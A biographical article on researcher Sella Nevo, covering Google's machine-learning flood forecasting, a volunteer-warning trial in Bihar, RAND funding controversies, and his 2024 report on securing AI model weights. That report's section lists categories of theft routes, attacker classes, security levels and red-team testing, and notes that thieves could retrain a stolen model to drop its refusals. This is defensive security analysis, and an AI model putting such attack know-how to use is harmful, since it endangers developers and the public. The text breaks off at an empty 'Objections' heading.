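# Sella Nevo: from flood forecasting at Google to AI security and biosecurity at RAND

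## Education, posts and the move from Google to RAND

Sella Nevo researches AI security and the prevention of biological catastrophes. As of November 2026, RAND's *Staff* page lists him as the founding director of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) and a principal researcher. Earlier, he led the group at Google that built a flood warning system with machine learning. His published work at RAND consists mostly of a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, its companion pieces, and several papers on biosecurity.

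RAND is an American research organization founded in the years after the Second World War and funded largely by the federal government. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* reported that it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue about a year after Jason Matheny, a former White House technology official, became its chief executive. Much of Nevo's work at RAND concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone who copies them can run the model. He worries most about the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

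### Early career and Google

Little public information is available about Nevo's education. The Org's *Sella Nevo*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Tel Aviv University and earlier leadership roles in a technological unit of the Israeli military, with a specialty in mathematical and algorithmic research. Zonebourse's *Nevo Sella*, on a French-language financial-data site, lists an undergraduate degree from the same university in 2009. Neither profile cites a source. The degree is probably right because it appears in both, but the military service is less certain because it appears only in The Org's profile.

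Google's research blog, a more reliable source, lists Nevo as a senior software engineer in two posts from 2019. *A Summary of the Google Flood Forecasting Meets Machine Learning Workshop* (Nevo and Aliment, 2019), published in March, describes a meeting of hydrologists and machine-learning researchers at the company's Tel Aviv office. *An Inside Look at Flood Forecasting* (Nevo, 2019) followed in September. He later headed the Karmel group at Google Research. *Sella Nevo*, an instructor biography on the online-course platform edX, credits that group with the flood forecasting initiative and several other humanitarian and environmental projects. In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo called the flood system the shared effort of about 30 people.

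During these years he also taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University. He became a venture partner at Firstime, an Israeli firm that invests in climate startups; Zonebourse dates that role from September 2020. He also joined the advisory board of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group concerned with food supply after a global catastrophe. He seems to have kept the Firstime and ALLFED roles after leaving Google, since his edX biography lists both as current alongside his post as a center director at RAND.

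### Effective altruism and Probably Good

Nevo was also an organizer in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He founded Effective Altruism Israel with Omer Nevo, a startup founder, and headed its board. The two spent several years giving career advice locally, then started Probably Good, a careers organization for a worldwide audience, with Sella Nevo as head of research.

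80,000 Hours, which would later host the 2024 podcast interview, already gave career advice of this kind. Probably Good's founders said that 80,000 Hours mostly advised people who wanted to work on its own list of priority problems, and was less useful to someone committed to global health, tied to one country, or staying inside a large corporation. Probably Good would start from the person's values and circumstances and look for the most useful career given those. The founders approached 80,000 Hours about the gap before launching, and they planned to send people there, or to the specialist Animal Advocacy Careers, where those were the better fit.

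They called this stance agnosticism. When advice depended on an unsettled moral or factual question, the site would state which assumptions made a career look promising, but it would not pretend to be neutral where good evidence or a professional consensus existed. The founders' list of open questions included how to keep this worldview consistent and how to tell whether the advice worked at all.

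Readers of the launch post argued about the name. One commenter thought it sounded like a shrug. A founder replied that he worried less about seeming low-quality than about raising expectations too high, because people might then follow the advice with too little thought. Around that time, Nevo wrote that the site would interview at least seven experts in a field before offering high-confidence advice about it, and at least three before publishing anything marked low-confidence. He used a similar method on a larger scale for RAND's model-weights report, which draws on interviews with about 30 security experts.

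### The move to RAND

Nevo most likely joined RAND in 2023, though the evidence is indirect. In a July 2026 interview for RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he said that "we" had started on AI evaluations three years earlier. In the August 2024 interview, he described the study of model weights as work from the past year. Both remarks point to mid-2023, which is consistent with RAND's list of his publications beginning in 2024.

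His first known rank was senior information scientist. The Org lists it alongside the title of director of the Meselson Center, so the two may have been one job. The Meselson Center worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. It was running by 2024, when it produced the model-weights report, and was one of the two original centers in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division.

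The center, whose job was to carry technical arguments about biology to policymakers, is almost certainly named after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. The Belfer Center's *Matthew S. Meselson Honored with the 2019 Future of Life Award* describes him as a driving force behind the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the production and stockpiling of such weapons. Meselson began working on the subject in 1963 as a summer consultant to the US arms control agency. As he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research site, told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to stop, because the United States gained nothing from a strategic weapon that anybody could afford. He spent the following years making that argument to officials, and a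 paper he wrote for Henry Kissinger helped persuade President Nixon to give up toxin weapons as well.

The other original center was the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, especially AI and biotechnology, change competition and threats between states. The two centers' areas overlapped from the start. Of the ten publications from 2024 and 2025 on RAND's list, seven are about biology and three about AI security, so Nevo's center, nominally focused on biology, was already doing work that could have fit within TASP.

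The two merged into CAST on 1 October 2025. RAND said the merger would bring policy analysis and technical expertise together, and it put Nevo in charge of a much wider program than his own publications cover. According to RAND, CAST studies the electricity and computing power that AI needs, AI in biotechnology, early detection of outbreaks, and "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants. CAST also runs Canary, a joint initiative with the evaluator METR that tests the risks of frontier models. Under Nevo, separate heads lead the work on AI policy, AI security, AI and biology, and biological risk.

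Asked by RAND in July 2026 what motivates him, Nevo described joining a program at 13 that supported lonely Holocaust survivors. After his first afternoon with one of them, he saw her appreciation and realized that he had done something that mattered that day, which he could not say of any earlier day in his life. He said he has tried ever since to ask himself how to do something that matters today.

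This explains Nevo's willingness to change fields better than it explains his choice of RAND. A remark he made in 2024 comes closer to explaining that choice. He told Rodriguez and Harris that governments, think tanks and AI companies all lacked people who understood information security well enough to write sensible policy, and called this a key bottleneck. He was recruiting for RAND at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but his own background in security and machine learning fits the need he described.

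### Funding and criticism

Donors pay for much of CAST's research, and RAND says that its researchers initiate much of that work themselves rather than on commission from a client. Gifts from RAND supporters also funded the model-weights report, which dates from the Meselson years. RAND's *About RAND Global and Emerging Risks* lists the division's philanthropic backers, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The list covers the whole division, which has five other research units, and gives no amounts, so it does not show how much of CAST's budget comes from any one donor.

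Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a grant of $10.5 million in October 2023, and its notice of a later grant lists $6 million for TASP. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, which Matheny divided among a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a research fund. Each grant went to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which keeps the funder out of individual studies but makes a great deal depend on him.

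In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the congressional fellows and think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported with money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms of systems already in use. Raji also feared that a licensing regime for advanced AI, which some people in the network favored, would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies likely to benefit, had financial and personal ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy.

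The article reported that RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It also reported that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had emailed a licensing proposal that April and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

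Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was not final. Hiday said that RAND's guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." He called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and argued that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CAST's reports include the same assurance about funders, among them *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which Nevo co-wrote.

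Hiday reasonably answers the charge that donors distort findings, and the article gives no example of a distorted finding. The same response answers the complaint about priorities less well. A donor who gives $5.5 million for research on catastrophic AI risk will get more of that research, even if nobody alters a result.

A second round of criticism concerned President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) relayed further Politico reporting on RAND's role in drafting it. In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to Matheny to demand an explanation. The senator asserted that RAND had an "outsized role", especially in the section requiring developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and that the order adopted all six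 recommendations from Alstott's testimony to Congress. The letter cites $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, which matches the April and October grants combined but understates the funding because it omits the $10 million for biosecurity.

The letter overreaches elsewhere. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although the money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it treats the whole matter as part of an accusation that the Biden administration was censoring speech. RAND says that its researchers supplied technical expertise because policymakers asked for it, and that Matheny had no role in crafting the order.

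Matheny and Alstott are the main RAND figures in both the article and the letter, and neither the licensing proposal nor the executive order belongs in an account of Nevo's own work. Nevo's ties to effective altruism are separate and public. He founded the movement's Israeli organization while building flood models at Google, and he publicly associated himself with the launch of Probably Good.

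## Flood forecasting at Google: a deployed system and a field trial

Google started its Flood Forecasting Initiative in 2017. The first warnings went out the next year in a pilot area around Patna, the capital of the Indian state of Bihar. The initiative covers riverine floods, in which a large river overflows its banks onto the surrounding plain. Most of the harm floods do to people occurs in developing countries, which often lack working warning systems. *ML for Flood Forecasting at Scale* (Nevo, Anisimov and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that even a short and imperfect warning can cut both deaths and economic damage by more than a third.

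### Why flood models were hard to scale

That paper was a research agenda, first presented at a 2018 workshop. Hydrologists usually fit a model to each river by hand, adjusting its parameters until the output matches past measurements. The work is slow and hard to teach, and a model with many adjustable parameters can fit past measurements well but fail on new floods. Machine learning could replace the hand-fitting, but a single river basin typically provides only hundreds to thousands of measurements, which is very little to train on. Simulating water flow across a continent also takes a lot of computing power.

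The team proposed to address the shortage of data by training on many rivers at once. The physics of water is the same everywhere, so what a model learns on one river should help it on another. In 2019 this was still a conjecture, and the Patna pilot used a conventional physics simulation. The simulation used river levels and short-term forecasts to map the land likely to flood. In tests on past floods at a resolution of 300 meters, it found over 90% of the flooded area, and over 75% of the area it marked as flooded did flood. But the simulations needed a lot of computation, the input data contained errors, and most of the work at each new location was still manual calibration.

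### From gauge reading to phone warning

By the 2021 monsoon the team had replaced the physics simulation with machine learning. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2022) describes the new system, which covered 376 river gauges in India and Bangladesh, including one at Hathidah, on the Ganges in Bihar. Each gauge had a warning level, a maximum lead time (how far ahead the system may forecast) and a surrounding area to map.

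The process starts with hourly river levels from the national water authorities. People who read gauges by hand make mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point. Software corrects these errors, checks readings that look implausible given the gauge's history, and fills short gaps by interpolation. The system also uses satellite rainfall estimates, which arrive about 12 hours late, and averages them over the land that drains to the gauge.

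The system then forecasts the river level. Most of the team's forecasts use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. One LSTM processes the past week of levels and rainfall at the gauge, along with ten days of levels from upstream gauges. A second LSTM starts from the first one's memory and predicts the level hour by hour, up to 48 hours ahead. The team used two networks because rainfall measurements are available only for the past.

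The system puts the 2019 conjecture into practice by using the same two networks for all the gauges. Only a small layer, which combines the upstream readings, differs from gauge to gauge, because the number of upstream gauges and the time water takes to travel from them vary. The system outputs a probability distribution, and users see the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles. If that range is too wide, typically more than 50 centimeters, the system shortens the gauge's lead time.

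The team also built a simpler linear model, which predicts the river level as a weighted sum of the previous 72 hours of readings, with separate weights for each gauge and each hour ahead. The system used this model at two gauges, where the LSTM did badly, and the LSTM at 165. At the other 209 it relied on forecasts from the Indian and Bangladeshi authorities, so Google's own river forecasts covered fewer than half of the gauges.

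Shortly before midnight on 11 August 2021, the LSTM forecast that the river at Hathidah would reach the highest level on record there by 22:00 the next day. When a forecast passes the warning level, the system feeds it into an inundation model, which maps the land that will flood at the predicted river level.

The more widely used inundation model, the thresholding model, learns a separate trigger level for every small square of land. In an invented example, satellite images show that a field near a gauge was dry when the river stood at 8 meters, wet at 9, dry at 10, and wet at 11 and 12. The model selects the trigger with the best ratio of correct flood calls to false ones, which is 11 meters, where both calls are correct. It then sets those two floods aside and repeats the search on the remaining images. The best trigger is now 9 meters, with one correct call and one false. Whether this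 lower trigger is used depends on how many false calls the team will tolerate. The system keeps a strict trigger and a lenient one, so a forecast of 12 meters would mark the field as likely to flood, and a forecast of 10 meters would mark it as less likely but possible.

The forecast for Hathidah used the manifold model, which also predicts depth but needs an elevation map of the ground. At the edge of a flood, the water surface and the ground are at the same height, so the model uses the ground height along the edges of past floods to estimate a smooth water surface between them. For a new forecast, it interpolates between these past surfaces and subtracts the ground height to get the depth at each point. The map for Hathidah showed water covering 533 square kilometers, compared with 163 when the river is low outside the monsoon season.

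Finally, the system sends forecasts directly to government agencies and the Red Cross, and publishes them in Google Search and Google Maps. For severe floods, it also sends a push notification in one of nine languages to phones inside the predicted flood area. After feedback from flooded regions, the team changed the alerts to give the expected rise or fall of the river rather than its absolute level.

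### Accuracy and reach

Hydrologists often score forecasts by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the river's average level. A perfect forecast scores 1. The LSTM's median score was 0.987, but high scores are easy to get on large rivers, which change so slowly that almost any forecast that starts from the current level will do well.

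A harder version of the score uses the last observed level as the baseline instead of the average level. The LSTM's median score was 0.67 and the linear model's was 0.60. At a typical gauge, the LSTM's squared error was therefore about a third of the error from assuming that the river would stay at its last observed level. The LSTM beat the linear model at 95% of gauges. At the LSTM's worst gauge it scored −0.61, so assuming no change would have been more accurate there. Adding rainfall helped only slightly.

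The median error was about 10 centimeters for forecasts one day ahead and 20 centimeters for forecasts two days ahead. The paper compares this with US National Weather Service forecasts for 51 gauges in Iowa, where the median errors one day ahead were 30 to 50 centimeters. The comparison is only a rough guide because the rivers are different.

The team scored the maps by F1, which combines the share of flooded land the model identified with the share of its flood predictions that were right. The thresholding model averaged 75% across 11 test areas, compared with 70% for the physics simulation, and scored higher in nine of them. In an earlier comparison by the group, the simulation also took about eight times as much manual work. Across a larger set of 126 areas, both machine-learning models had a median F1 of 69%.

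To simulate an unprecedented flood, the team also tested each model on the highest flood in an area's record after removing it and any similar floods from the training data. The medians rose to about 76%, but the thresholding model's scores ranged from 97% down to 2% in the worst area, where its map was close to useless. The manifold model's depth predictions are harder to judge because the team had no depth measurements to check them against.

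The new maps were much finer than the pilot's. A square kilometer holds about 11 squares of 300 by 300 meters, 400 of 50 by 50, and about 3,900 of 16 by 16, the size used in 2021. Maps this fine allow a warning to cover one end of a village instead of the whole village. But the team scored the maps on squares of 64 by 64 meters, so the F1 scores do not show how accurate the maps were at 16 meters. All these scores also come from pre-2021 floods held out of training, not from the live warnings.

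In the 2021 season the system covered close to 470,000 square kilometers, home to more than 350 million people. (The paper's discussion section gives 287,000 square kilometers, possibly because that figure covers only the areas with flood maps.) Google sent about 115 million notifications to about 22 million people. These counts are good evidence that the system worked at scale, but they do not measure how many people read a warning, believed it and moved their family or animals in time.

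### Rivers without gauges

The 2021 system needed a working gauge and several years of records, which many rivers lack. Frederik Kratzert had already found that an LSTM could outperform conventional models on American rivers left out of its training data, even when the conventional models had been calibrated on those rivers. Grey Nearing and colleagues extended this approach worldwide in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, published in *Nature* in 2024.

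Nearing and colleagues used records from 5,680 gauges and tested the model on gauges left out of its training, to simulate rivers without gauges. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), run by the European Union's Copernicus program. The new model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day, which could give people more time to move livestock or harvest a field early.

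Nevo deserves only part of the credit for this result. Google Research lists him 11th of 18 authors, but his position does not indicate how much he contributed, because the names between Nearing (first) and Yossi Matias (last) are in alphabetical order. He was the first author of both the 2019 and 2022 papers.

### The trial in Bihar

Even an accurate forecast doesn't help people who never receive it. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Jogender Yadav, whose village flooded in 2022, received no warning. "The river herself tells us when she is coming," Yadav said in Yale University's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*.

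Two economists, Maulik Jagnani of Tufts University and Rohini Pande of Yale, set up a randomized trial to see whether local volunteers could close this gap. Nevo was involved early on and is credited with them on a set of slides about the trial, *Evaluating the Impact of a Flood Forecasting Initiative* (2021). The trial's registration, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (2019), lists only Jagnani and Pande as investigators.

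The trial covers 319 panchayats, local governments of two to five villages each, in 12 districts. According to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*, more than 3.6 million people live in these panchayats. A computer randomly assigned 160 panchayats to have trained volunteers, who spread Google's alerts by loudspeaker, phone, text message and home visits. The other 159 had no volunteers. Android users in both groups received the alerts on their phones.

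The trial therefore measures what volunteers add to phone alerts, and every group in it receives Google's forecasts. A benefit from volunteers would still be indirect evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since spreading false warnings would be unlikely to help people much.

IDinsight, a research organization, reports early results in *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025). It collected the 2023 survey data, and Jagnani and Pande led the evaluation.

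| Volunteers compared with phone alerts alone | 2022 season | 2023 season |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 (up 294%) | 3.52 (up 503%) |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages imply that households without volunteers received fewer than one alert per season on average. Phone notifications alone reached these villages poorly, even though Google was sending tens of millions of them.

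Households with volunteers also spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, which IDinsight calls a 35.5% decrease, and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which it calls an 8.9% decrease. Both percentages imply the same baseline of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably percentages of total medical spending, not of illness and injury spending separately. Among the households with the worst flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being. They were less likely to take out loans, mortgage assets or cut back on essentials.

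The results are promising, but IDinsight gives no standard errors or confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how much of each difference could be chance. The surveyors also reached only about 79% of the sampled households. If the floods drove some families away, the missing households could be among the worst affected.

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nevo said that trials had shown fewer injuries and lower costs. The lower costs match IDinsight's figures, but the claim about injuries goes a little further than they do, since people can spend less on treatment without having fewer injuries. Neither the lower costs nor any reduction in injuries can be attributed to Google's phone alerts alone. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2025, with an end date of July 2026, and Jagnani lists the study on his website without naming a journal.

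Other groups have used volunteers to pass on the warnings. The Indian Red Cross Society's *Improving Flood early warning alert system* describes a joint project with Google that trained around 1,100 volunteers with smartphones in Bihar and Assam.

### Is flood work a good use of money?

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Flooding is not a promising cause area*, the user OscarD argued against making floods a priority. The post compared flood deaths with the 1.6 million deaths from tuberculosis in 2021 and the 0.6 million from malaria. Flood deaths are also spread thinly around the world, so a project in any one place will prevent few of them. OscarD also counted economic damage, giving it more moral weight in poor countries, but still concluded that donors could do more good elsewhere.

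Nevo, replying under the username sella, welcomed the post but thought quite a few details of its cost-effectiveness estimate were inaccurate. He said it would be surprising if 50 hours of investigation gave the same answers as six years of work by different people. In that case, he joked, Google would have wasted a lot of money on outside analyses and randomized trials. He noted that his views came mostly from early warning systems, which are only one part of flood management.

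Yet even after years of work on flooding, he agreed with the main conclusion that floods should not be a top priority for major funders such as Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The relatively low death toll helps explain why. J-PAL puts flood deaths at over 45,000 from 2011 to 2020, or about 4,500 a year. That is less than a hundredth of annual deaths from malaria.

Whether a particular program is worth funding depends on more than the death toll. Warnings can be cheap, and IDinsight reports an estimate that each dollar spent on the Bihar program would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs during a severe flood season. A donor would need to know how often such seasons occur, and whether the cost includes building the forecasts or only training the volunteers. Another commenter argued that people with influence over governments should take good policy opportunities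 when they appear, even outside their usual priorities. OscarD accepted that flood policies that were unusually easy to achieve would change the answer.

### Collaborators and side projects

The 2022 paper has 31 authors. Efrat Morin, an earth scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was its second author and corresponding author. Kratzert's earlier research supplied much of the case for using LSTMs, and he later led Caravan, a public dataset of river records from around the world. Nearing led the *Nature* paper and a 2022 study on feeding recent river measurements into LSTMs. Guy Shalev co-authored most of the group's main papers, from the 2018 workshop onward.

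Matias and Avinatan Hassidim are the last two names on the 2022 paper, a position that usually indicates senior authorship. Matias also wrote Google's public announcement of the Patna pilot, and Hassidim held a post at Bar-Ilan University while working at Google.

Nevo's research at Google went beyond floods. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 15 of his papers from 2019 to 2023, including one on predicting where locusts breed in Africa and another on detecting buildings and roads in satellite images. For the locust paper, the researchers had to generate artificial examples of locust-free places to train their models, because people seldom report looking for locusts and finding none.

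### The system since Nevo left

Google has continued to expand the system without Nevo. Tal Ikan, Deborah Cohen and Oren Gilon presented a global early warning system for severe floods (*SEA*, 2025). Cohen and Gilon had worked with Nevo on the *Nature* paper.

The Xylom reported that Google now issues forecasts for river basins in over 80 countries, and that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, planned to use the forecasts in Bangladesh in 2026. GiveDirectly would check them against the country's own river gauges, warn farmers four days ahead, and begin assistance when more than half of a village was likely to flood. In a similar project in Nigeria's Kogi State, it gave cash to 4,463 people before the floods of August 2024, and many of them spent it on improving their farms.

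## Protecting AI model weights: a study built on expert interviews

Nevo's team at Google could check its forecasts against what the rivers did, but his main study at RAND had no comparable record of thefts because spies seldom reveal that they have stolen software. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in August 2024, he named only two leaks of capable AI models, Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither developer had guarded its weights closely. So he and his co-authors asked people who attack or defend computer systems for a living how a serious theft might happen and what would stop it.

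The result was *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report of about 150 pages. It lists ways to steal a model, estimates which attackers could use each one, and proposes five levels of protection. Dan Lahav was then at the security company Pattern Labs, and Irregular names him as its chief executive in its *Securing AI Model Weights*. The other co-authors, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott, were at RAND. Matheny had co-written an interim version in 2023.

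### Why start with the weights?

A frontier model's weights are the product of all the money, data, computing power and research that go into training it. Nevo cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy would usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The developer could not monitor what people asked the stolen copy to do, and the thief could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

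Weights are also easier to protect than some other assets, such as the model's basic design, which an engineer could memorize. The weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them.

Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo agreed that this matters if the worry is economic competition, though he thought a theft could still give a country years of advantage. He was more worried about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model comes out.

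I would expect both advantages to shrink with time.

In their 2026 follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost roughly $28 million to match a year later and $10 million after two years. More groups could then afford to train a dangerous model themselves, so protecting weights mostly delays the spread of such models.

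Nevo told Rodriguez that a developer's code, algorithms and training data need protection as well as its model weights, and that people can abuse a model through its ordinary interface without stealing anything. He also raised the issue of integrity, or making sure that nobody secretly alters a model. The 2024 report leaves all of these for other work.

### The experts and the attacks

RAND (2024) lists 32 interviewees, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior jobs there. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats.

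With their help, the team identified 38 attack routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing login credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach
- unauthorized physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

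Most of these have precedents outside AI. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russian intelligence compromised a software supplier and gained a way into 18,000 organizations. It chose more than 200 of them for further attack, and investigators estimated that the group went undetected for about 14 months.

The team then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) to match each one. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

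| Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Examples | Main features of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: standard security products and settings |
| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers after easy targets | SL2: industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3: tighter access, two independent layers of defense |
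| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: weights on an isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (over 80%). The hypothetical target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps.

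These scores helped determine which measures belong at which level. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a program against insider threats first appears at SL3. The most capable states score 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, including all five in the human intelligence category.

The report's counts are not always consistent. Its summary gives about a dozen routes that only states could plausibly use, its main text gives eight, and the printed scores imply nine. The budgets may also become outdated. Nevo told RAND in July 2026 that AI may soon run whole cyberattacks for people with no skill, which would make an attacker's staff and money a poorer guide to its abilities.

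### What can interviews establish about secret attackers?

The experts largely agreed about amateurs and ordinary criminals, whose attacks companies see by the tens of thousands every year. They disagreed much more about states. Some thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, and others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejected the first view because states have broken into organizations with better security than that. He thought the second was overstated because states have sometimes wanted a particular secret and failed to get it, though this still leaves a wide range of possible views between the two.

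Many national security experts told the team that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A count of public attacks would therefore underestimate what states can do, and the interviews helped to correct for this.

Outsiders can't check testimony about secret attacks. The team included a few routes that had no public evidence of use because several experts said attackers had used them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. A score for a rare state technique may therefore depend on a few people's impressions.

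The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people believed in 2024 and where they disagreed, but they can't show how often undetected attacks succeed. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence if they learned about the same attacks from the same sources.

### Fewer people with access

Nevo and colleagues recommended eight urgent priorities, most of which they thought companies could achieve within about a year. One was to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

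He illustrated the danger with a calculation. If 50 employees can copy the weights and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The chance of a leak is therefore about 64%. With 10 employees, it falls to about 18%. To lower it to 10% with all 50, the chief executive would need to be about 99.8% confident in each.

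The calculation assumes that everyone is equally trustworthy, that anyone who tries to steal the weights succeeds, and that each person decides independently. If shared pressures instead led either all 50 people or none of them to steal the weights, the chance of a leak would be only 2%. Nevo also gave no time period, and a 2% risk per year is much higher than a 2% risk over a career.

Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic" but thought a 98% chance that any one person would not leak the weights was generous, given how much the weights are worth to someone offering bribes or making threats. There is some reason to doubt that, because the same formula gives a 98% chance of a leak with 200 people, yet Nevo knew of no theft from a lab that was guarding its weights closely. The 2% chance of a leak per person may be too high, would-be thieves may have failed, or some thefts may remain secret.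 Cutting the number of people with access should reduce the risk in any case.

Many researchers need the weights to do their jobs, so Nevo proposed letting them use the weights without being able to copy them. They could run only code that security experts had approved, or run their own code on a server that strictly limits how much information comes out. He suggested a limit of 100 bits per second, since people can't meaningfully take in more than that. At that speed, extracting one terabyte would take about 2,500 years. For the rare work that needs unrestricted access, researchers could work in a secure room and take no data out.

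Some experts thought output limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

### Confidential computing and realistic tests

Companies routinely encrypt data while storing or sending it, but they normally have to decrypt it to use it. Confidential computing is meant to keep data secure during use too. A protected area of a chip holds the decryption key and runs only approved code, so the weights are never readable outside that area. The experts were unusually united in supporting this approach, although the hardware was not ready for wide use in 2024.

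Nevo warned against treating it as a complete solution. It does not stop people from misusing the model through its normal interface or from learning to imitate the model from its answers. It also gives little protection against sophisticated physical attacks or tampering in the hardware supply chain, and the company must still trust whoever sets up the system. The team placed it at SL4, and Nevo thought it would not be enough against some attackers.

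Because nobody can prove from first principles that a system is secure, Nevo also wanted companies to hire skilled teams to try to steal the weights. Such a test can easily give false comfort, because a few people with a small budget can't match a state that spends years on an operation. He therefore suggested giving the team a head start, such as inside information, login credentials or permission to skip a few difficult defenses. If the team succeeds, the company can't dismiss the result because of the head start, which stands in for resources a real attacker would have.

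He also thought that the company's security staff should not know what the testers are doing, and that the testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed undetected. The testers should come from outside the company if governments or the public are to rely on the results.

### Why the top level was out of reach

In 2024, RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, and the team thought no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, highly capable state. SL5 would require special hardware that processes customers' queries without exposing the weights, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The team estimated that developing and installing the necessary measures might take about five years.

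SL5 would also make everyday work much harder. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent failure. Even SL5 is defined cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, while SL4 is defined as one that can "likely" thwart most standard ones.

### Objections

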